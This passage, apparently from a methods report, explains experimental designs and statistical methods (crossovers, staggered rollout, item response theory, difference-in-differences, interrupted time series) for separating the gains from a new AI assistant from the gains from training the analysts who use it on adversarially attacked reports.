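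Another solution is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI. This pilot compares two models while random assignment keeps the groups similar, so it corresponds to one row of the two-by-two table. Training a random half of the participants would supply the other row.

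Experiments that fix the task don't measure any benefit from choosing different work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, rather than its speed, because the two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would not have been worth making by hand. Comparing the time needed with and without AI would then overstate the benefit. This matters less for the desk, since its analysts have to judge whatever reports arrive.

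### Parallel groups, crossovers and staggered introduction

In the desk's experiment, each analyst works under only one of the four combinations. This design, called parallel groups, is the easiest to interpret, but differences in skill between analysts add random error. A crossover design reduces that error by having every analyst use both models, on different reports. Half the analysts start with the old model and half with the new one, so that general improvement with practice affects both models' scores equally.

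The main risk is carry-over, in which working with one model changes how an analyst later works with the other. Suppose practice alone adds 3 points in the second period, and untrained analysts get these scores:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Old model first | Old model: 60% | New model: 75% |
| New model first | New model: 72% | Old model: 67% |

With practice alone, the old model's score in the second period would have been 63%. It was 4 points higher, which suggests that analysts learned something from the new model, perhaps which records to check, and kept applying it after switching to the old model. Averaged over both periods, the new model scores 73.5% and the old one 63.5%, a difference of 10 points, although the true effect in the first period was 12. A pause between the periods would hardly help, because the analysts would remember what they had learned. The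 desk could use only the first period's results, but that would turn the experiment back into a comparison of parallel groups.

This kind of crossover doesn't work for training, because analysts can't unlearn what they were taught. The desk can still train a random half of its analysts and have all of them use both models. The METR trial with 16 programmers switched between AI and no AI from task to task, which is a finer version of the crossover. Frequent switching spreads the effects of practice evenly across the two conditions, but gives people many chances to carry habits from one to the other.

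With staggered introduction, everyone eventually receives both changes, on dates decided by lot. Suppose the desk divides its analysts into four teams:

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither | Model | Model | Both | Both |
| B | Neither | Training | Training | Both | Both |
| C | Neither | Neither | Model | Model | Both |
| D | Neither | Neither | Training | Training | Both |

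Comparing teams within the same month prevents a stronger red team or harder reports from distorting the result. In month 2, comparing team B with teams C and D shows that training adds 8 points with the old model. In month 4, comparing teams A and B with team C shows that it adds 13 points with the new model. The 5-point difference is the interaction between training and the model.

No month contains all four combinations, so this calculation assumes that the effect of training does not change over time. If the effect fades after the first weeks, the estimated interaction will be wrong. In month 4, for example, team A has just finished its course, but team B took it two months earlier. With only four teams, one unusually good team could also distort the result.

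Staggered introduction suits organisations that would make the changes gradually anyway. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased product launches a missed opportunity for this kind of research, because companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. The method works only if the introduction dates are unrelated to people's ability or enthusiasm. If the keenest team gets the new model first, its existing advantage will look like an effect of the model.

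### How many people the experiment needs

An interaction takes far more people to detect than the effect of the model or the training. Suppose each analyst judges 20 attacked reports, and the analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The table shows how many people parallel groups would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% significance level (author's calculation):

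| Effect | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| New model, averaged over trained and untrained analysts | 14.5 points | about 36 |
| Training, averaged over both models | 10.5 points | about 64 |
| Interaction | 5 points | about 1,130 |

The first two effects equal the Shapley shares. With *n* people in each group, their standard error is 15 / √*n*, and the interaction's standard error is twice as large. Doubling the standard error quadruples the number of people needed for an effect of a given size. The interaction is also only about a third as large as the model's average effect, which multiplies the number needed by a further factor of more than eight.

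A crossover would need fewer people, but each would have to judge 40 reports instead of 20. About 250 people would be enough to detect the interaction if an analyst's score varies by about 10 points from one set of 20 reports to the next and everyone benefits about equally from the new model.

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, divided into four parallel groups, could reliably detect only interactions of about 16 points or more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends calculating in advance how many people are needed to detect interactions, and using a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. That level would require still larger studies, with about 1,900 people in parallel groups to detect the desk's 5-point interaction.

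*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes the opposite view. Based on a pilot with volunteers, it concludes that uplift studies should aim for a detailed description of how AI changes the way people work, not for statistical power or formal tests. Such a description could help the desk understand why its course works, but it can't show whether the interaction is 5 points or zero.

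With 20 analysts in parallel groups of five, the desk could estimate the model's average effect as 14.5 points, give or take about 13. The margin for the interaction would be about 26 points either way, so the desk could not tell whether it was positive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, provisionally recommends stating what a small study lacks the power to show. The desk should therefore report the interaction with its margin of error instead of concluding that there is no interaction.

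Money may be less of an obstacle than staff. According to METR, the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed. Once researchers have recruited the participants, adding another model for them to use is fairly simple.

### Contact between groups

Trained analysts may tell untrained colleagues what they have learned. If the untrained analysts pick up a quarter of the benefit this way, the effect of training with the old model will appear to be 6 points instead of 8. The desk can prevent much of this by training whole teams instead of individuals. The price is a larger experiment, because people on the same team tend to resemble each other. If teams have *m* members and a share *ρ* of the variation in scores comes from differences between teams, the number of people needed grows by this factor:

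1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For teams of five and a share of 10%, the factor is 1.4, so the desk would need 40% more people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in a control group, who are meant to work without AI, may still use commercial AI tools after hours or encounter AI through an ordinary search engine. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested blocking websites, monitoring use, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules. The experimenters can then exclude those people's results, but the people who cheat may be the ones who found the work hardest, and leaving them out would make the control group look better than it was. It is safer to report the results both with and without them.

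### Models that change or disappear

A provider can alter a model during an experiment without telling anyone. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches every group on the same day, the comparison between trained and untrained analysts is still fair, although it no longer describes a single model. If the update changes only the new model, it will account for part of the measured difference between the old and new models.

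Speed also matters. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. A year-long experiment may produce sound results about a model that nobody uses any more, though its findings about the training may remain useful for longer.

The provider may also retire the old model before the experiment begins. The desk could then measure only the 72% and 85% in the right-hand column of its table. It would learn that training adds 13 points with the new model, but not whether training would have added 8 or 13 with the old one. The spring score of 60% could not reliably replace a missing measurement, because it came from different reports in different months.

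The desk can prepare for this by writing and sealing a stock of attacked reports while the old model is still available, then saving the model's summaries and recommendations for them. Analysts can judge those reports months later with the saved output on their screens. This works because the assistant reads each report before the analyst does and gives its advice once, so it would not work for a chatbot that has to answer an analyst's questions. If the old model is gone and the desk has saved nothing, it will have to estimate the shares statistically from its records.

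## Separating the shares statistically when everything changes at once

Many programmes repair the model and train the people whenever each is ready, and only later ask which helped, so they have to work from records rather than an experiment. Statistical methods can replace some of the missing comparisons, but only if certain assumptions hold, and attackers can violate several of them.

### Putting different rounds on one scale

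The reports desk's records cover different analysts judging different reports in each round. Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers, separates a person's ability from an item's difficulty:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

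Suppose the analysts within each round are equally able and work without the assistant. In spring they judge 50% of the anchor reports correctly. The desk sets the difficulty of those reports to 0, which makes the analysts' ability 0 as well. In autumn the analysts judge 73% of the same anchors correctly, but only 50% of a fresh set. Their ability is now 1, and the difficulty of the fresh reports is also 1. The spring analysts would have judged only 27% of the fresh reports correctly, so the analysts improved even though the score on each round's own reports stayed at 50%.

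In autumn the desk should give each anchor only to people who did not judge it in spring. The method works with different people in each round, but only if the anchors stay equally difficult. If nine anchors became easier by one unit and the tenth by three, the tenth probably resembled an example from the summer course, and the desk should drop it. If the course made all ten easier by the same amount, the desk would mistake this for a general improvement.

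*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a version of the formula that also subtracts each grader's severity, so a stricter grader in autumn doesn't make the analysts look worse, as long as the old and new graders have both graded some of the same answers.

The same paper treats a new AI model as a change of test, because people who can't do a task may copy the AI's answer. If copying works with probability *c*, and a person can do the task with probability *F*, the chance of success is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*. Suppose *F* is 50%, the old assistant is correct on 20% of difficult reports, and the new one is correct on 60%. The analyst's success rate then rises from 60% to 80%, even if the analyst has learned nothing.

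The desk can measure *c* by running each assistant alone on the same reports. A higher *c* also makes the test less informative about people. To measure its analysts as well as it could with a test that copying can't pass, the desk would need 1.5 times as many reports with the old assistant and four times as many with the new one. The formula assumes that capable analysts never follow bad advice, so it doesn't suit attacked reports.

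### Ability alone and ability with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026), Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann use item response theory to estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Each question also has two difficulties, one for people working alone and one for people working with AI.

Their main data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). The analysis covers 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with 11,008 answers in total. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine others while chatting with an AI. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random.

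People alone got 55.5% of their questions right. After allowing for differences between people and questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o added 24 percentage points and working with Llama added 16. The margins of error overlap, so GPT-4o's advantage is uncertain. People who were weakest on their own gained most, partly because the strongest had little room to improve.

AI also did some harm. By their estimate, people would have been right alone but wrong with AI on 8.6% of questions for GPT-4o and 12.3% for Llama. These are about 15% and 21% of the questions they would have got right alone. Changes from wrong to right were much more common, at 29% and 25% of all questions.

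These rates come from simulated answers. Chang and colleagues observed real changes of mind by having about half the participants answer each question alone before consulting the AI. These participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The observed loss may be smaller than the simulated one because people who have committed to an answer are slower to abandon it. A simulation that draws the two answers separately would also count some random mistakes as harmful switches.

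People's ability when working alone and their ability with the AI had a correlation of 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Among people with six solo answers instead of three, the correlation was 0.64. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because three questions measure a person's ability poorly. However, only people who answered before consulting the AI had a second set of solo answers, and that order may itself raise the correlation. Both figures are well below 1, so a desk can't assume that its best unaided analysts will also be its best with an assistant.

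Riedl and Weidmann also had a language model rate how much people's messages took account of what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not reliably better alone. A course might be able to teach this skill, but nobody in the study received training, so the result doesn't show that a course would work.

### Questions the AI could not solve

People did better with AI than alone even on questions the AI couldn't solve, which suggests they gained by more than copying right answers. Riedl and Weidmann classed a question as unsolvable if the AI alone was right at most half the time. AI raised people's performance by 0.80 units on the ability scale for these questions and by 1.40 for the others. If people alone get a question right half the time, those gains would raise their success rate to 69% and 80% respectively. People who gained more on one kind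 of question also tended to gain more on the other, with a correlation of 0.80.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI took its solo test under a handicap. It had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any working, whereas in the chats it could explain its reasoning. Chang and colleagues also tested both models with free-text answers. The table weights all questions equally and uses the people who could consult the AI immediately (author's calculation):

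| | AI alone, one letter | AI alone, free text | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 64% | 69% |

Many of the "unsolvable" questions were therefore ones the AI could solve in an ordinary chat. When the AI's free-text scores are the baseline, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, and only people with Llama did better than both people alone and the model alone. In one ChatBench pilot, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of those new answers matched the AI's.

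A separate analysis in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* does use the free-text scores. It estimates that, on questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone, the two together beat the better of them by 4.6 percentage points (interval 0.9 to 8.1). Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the conversation itself, but this part is much smaller than the headline gains.

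In the table, the gap between the two models is 32 points in the one-letter test, 23 in free text and 9 when people use them. A programme that estimated a new model's share of the improvement from its benchmark score would probably give the model far too much credit.

People can also fail to get a right answer from a model that is able to give it. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right when given the full text. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In most of them, the person had not copied the question closely, and some people had left out essential details. Teaching people to ask better questions might therefore prevent some of these wrong answers without a new model.

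### One-way advice

Riedl and Weidmann then analysed a second dataset, from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. It contains 65,840 answers from 1,621 people, who either worked alone or saw an AI's fixed answer and could not question it. With the AI, people were more accurate overall than either people or the AI alone, but the gain depended on whether the AI was right:

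| Task | AI accuracy | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Law school admission questions | 65% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The AI was wrong on 23 items, and people with AI did worse than people alone on all of them. If these effects stayed the same, the AI would do more harm than good on the book reviews once its error rate passed about 37% (author's calculation). People also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI. An analyst who defers easily will look skilled while the AI is reliable, and careless once an attacker has misled it, even if the analyst hasn't changed.

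Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast between the datasets as a sign that conversation produces gains that one-way advice can't. But the tasks also differed, and so did what counted as the AI being wrong. In the second dataset people saw the wrong answer, while in the first the AI had failed a one-letter test and might still have given the right answer in the chat. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to conversation or fixed advice on the same questions. The second dataset is more relevant to the desk, because the desk's assistant gives a recommendation before the analyst starts.

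### What an adversarial version would need

The order of the conditions is a minor problem. Everyone worked alone first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with 3,056 further answers from people who worked alone for a second period. They found slight fatigue, which suggests they had underestimated the AI's benefit a little.

The choice of questions and models is a bigger limitation. Both models date from 2024, and a strong model of late 2026 would probably answer nearly all these questions correctly, so the test would mostly measure whether people copied its answers. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of an analyst's work, such as deciding which records to check. Nobody was trying to mislead the people or the AI.

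In an adversarial version, each person would judge some reports alone, some with an assistant working normally, and some with an assistant that an attacker has misled, in random order. Researchers could then estimate a third ability, resisting a misled assistant, and check whether it differs from the other two. They would need to save the assistant's exact responses to each person, because an attack that didn't change its advice can't test whether the person would resist misleading advice. They would also need several families of attack, since an analyst who resists one may fall for another.

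To separate the effect of new models from the effect of training people, the study would have to include both old and new models and both trained and untrained people. Each person would also need to review many attacked reports. Someone who catches 10 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, so 20 reports per person would be enough to compare groups but not individuals.

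### Difference-in-differences

When one group changes and a similar one does not, an evaluator can use the second to estimate what would have happened to the first anyway. Suppose the desk gets a new assistant in June, and its score on attacked reports rises from 60% to 75%. A sister desk keeps the old assistant and rises from 58% to 63%. The difference-in-differences estimate is:

(75 − 60) − (63 − 58) = 10 points

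This assumes that without the new assistant, the first desk would also have gained 5 points. The two desks need not have started at the same level. If their scores changed by similar amounts over several earlier rounds, the assumption is more believable, though this can't prove it.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) used this method on 95,522 security incidents, comparing 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not. Three months after adoption, the adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to the others, though this was barely statistically significant. There was no clear effect in the first two months.

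The assumption could easily fail here. An organisation might buy the tool because its security team received a larger budget, which also pays for more analysts, other software and training. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that such changes make it impossible to isolate the tool's effect using these data. Organisations that expected to benefit most were also the most likely to buy the tool.

The comparison also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or proportional terms. Bono and colleagues assumed equal proportional changes, so that if one organisation's average time rose from 10 to 12, another's would rise from 100 to 120 rather than to 102. If one desk's miss rate fell from 40% to 20% and the other's from 20% to 10%, the first desk's rate would have fallen by 10 percentage points more than the second's, but by the same proportion.

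Real attackers can also distort the estimate by moving between desks. If the new assistant drives them to the sister desk, that desk's score may fall from 58% to 50%. The estimate would then be 15 + 8, or 23 points, with 8 of those points coming from harm to the sister desk. Planted reports avoid this problem if the red team attacks both desks equally.

*Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, points out that when groups adopt a tool at different times, the later ones may gain more because they learn from the earlier ones' experience. In that case, the desk should report results for early and late adopters separately rather than as one average.

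### Interrupted time series

A desk with no comparison group can compare its results with its own earlier trend. Suppose its miss rate falls by one point a month, from 45% to 40% over six months. The desk then installs a new assistant, and over the next six months the rate falls from 32% to 27%. The average miss rate is 13 points lower in the second period than in the first. But the old trend would have taken the rate from 39% to 34%, so the new assistant's apparent effect is 7 points.

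Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the usual formula:

outcome = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after + β3 × time × after

"After" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. If time counts from the month of the change, β0 is the level the old trend predicts for that month, β1 is the old trend, β2 is the sudden jump and β3 is the change in trend. For the desk, these are 39, −1, −7 and 0.

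One example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11%. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the outcome around the same time. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that Italian hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic test, which might have changed how many cases they recorded. The desk would face the same problem if its graders stopped counting notes of doubt as misses in the month the new assistant arrived.

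Later events can also change the estimated effect of a reform. *Impact of Integrated Care on the Rate of Hospitalization* examined a reform that joined health and social care in the Swedish town of Norrtälje. Further reforms in 2009 and 2010 let in new private providers. When the researchers allowed for another change of trend in 2009, the differences between Norrtälje and the rest of Stockholm became statistically significant. They then repeated the analysis using only the three years on either side of the original reform.

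Attributing sudden improvement to the model and gradual improvement to the people is unreliable, because a new tool can take months to show an effect, as it did among the organisations that adopted Security Copilot, and a course can work at once and then fade. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding what shape of curve to expect before looking at the results, because choosing it afterwards makes a chance pattern look like an effect.

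### When the data cannot separate the two

If every analyst receives the training and the new model on the same day, the data cannot separate their effects. Every split that adds up to the total gain fits the records equally well, including one in which the training did harm. Testing more analysts for more months would measure the total more precisely but would not separate the effects.

Randomly choosing who gets a whole package of changes doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes. *Prevention Science and Health Equity* describes a study that randomly assigned communities to receive a set of programmes against drug use and delinquency among young people. The study could measure the effect of the set but not of each programme. *Strengthening tobacco control research* reports a similar difficulty with tobacco laws, which governments often adopt together. As remedies, it mentions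 evaluating such laws as a group or using Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions. If two changes always happen together, a Bayesian analysis will still produce a separate estimate for each, but the split between them will come from the assumptions.

A small gap in timing helps only a little. Suppose two of the desk's twenty analysts miss the course and take it a month later. The desk can compare them with the other 18 during that month, but if individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is more than 20 points either way (author's calculation). Anthropic had a similar problem when it judged Anvil's effect on live traffic, because it had also made other changes to its safeguards.

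If the old model is still available, the desk can create the missing comparison afterwards. It could have a random half of its trained analysts go back to that model for a month, on planted reports only, to measure what the new model adds for trained people. New recruits could use the new model before taking the course, which would give an estimate for untrained people, although recruits also have less experience.

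Sometimes people and the AI change each other. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent more than a year building an AI assistant inside a security team, while the analysts adapted its behaviour to their needs. Analysts who shaped it more became more comfortable trusting its output. In such a case, dividing credit between the model and the people makes little sense unless the records show who changed the assistant's instructions and when.

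### The records to keep

A programme has to start its records before the first change, because it can't reconstruct most of them later:

| Record | Why the programme needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions for every decision, and who changed them | To separate a new model from new instructions |
| The analyst's first answer, before any AI advice | To measure changes in unaided judgment |
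| The AI's exact output and the full transcript | To tell bad advice from a badly put question |
| Each analyst's training dates, course content and attendance | To compare people before and after training |
| A lasting code for each analyst, with dates of joining and leaving | To separate learning from changes in staff |
| Each item's text, source, type of attack and earlier use | To link rounds through anchors |
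| The red team's tools, access and hours | To detect stronger or weaker attacks |
| The grader and the grading rule for every verdict | To regrade old answers under new rules |
| Dates of other changes, such as new software or a heavier workload | To identify rival explanations |

Recording the model version for each person helped in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through that study, and the researchers let participants use it. Because they had recorded which participants did so (only 11%), they could check whether the new model had affected the results. They found no significant effect, but with so few users they could have missed a modest one.

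A version name may not be enough to repeat a study of a model that runs on its provider's computers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that doing so depends on logs, prompts and other details of the model's use. The desk should also run a few fixed reports through the assistant every week, which may reveal changes the provider did not announce.

The desk could limit the work of collecting first answers by asking for them on a random tenth of reports and letting analysts handle the rest as usual. Improvement in those answers would be evidence that the analysts themselves had changed, though it would not show whether they had learned from the course or from working with the new model.
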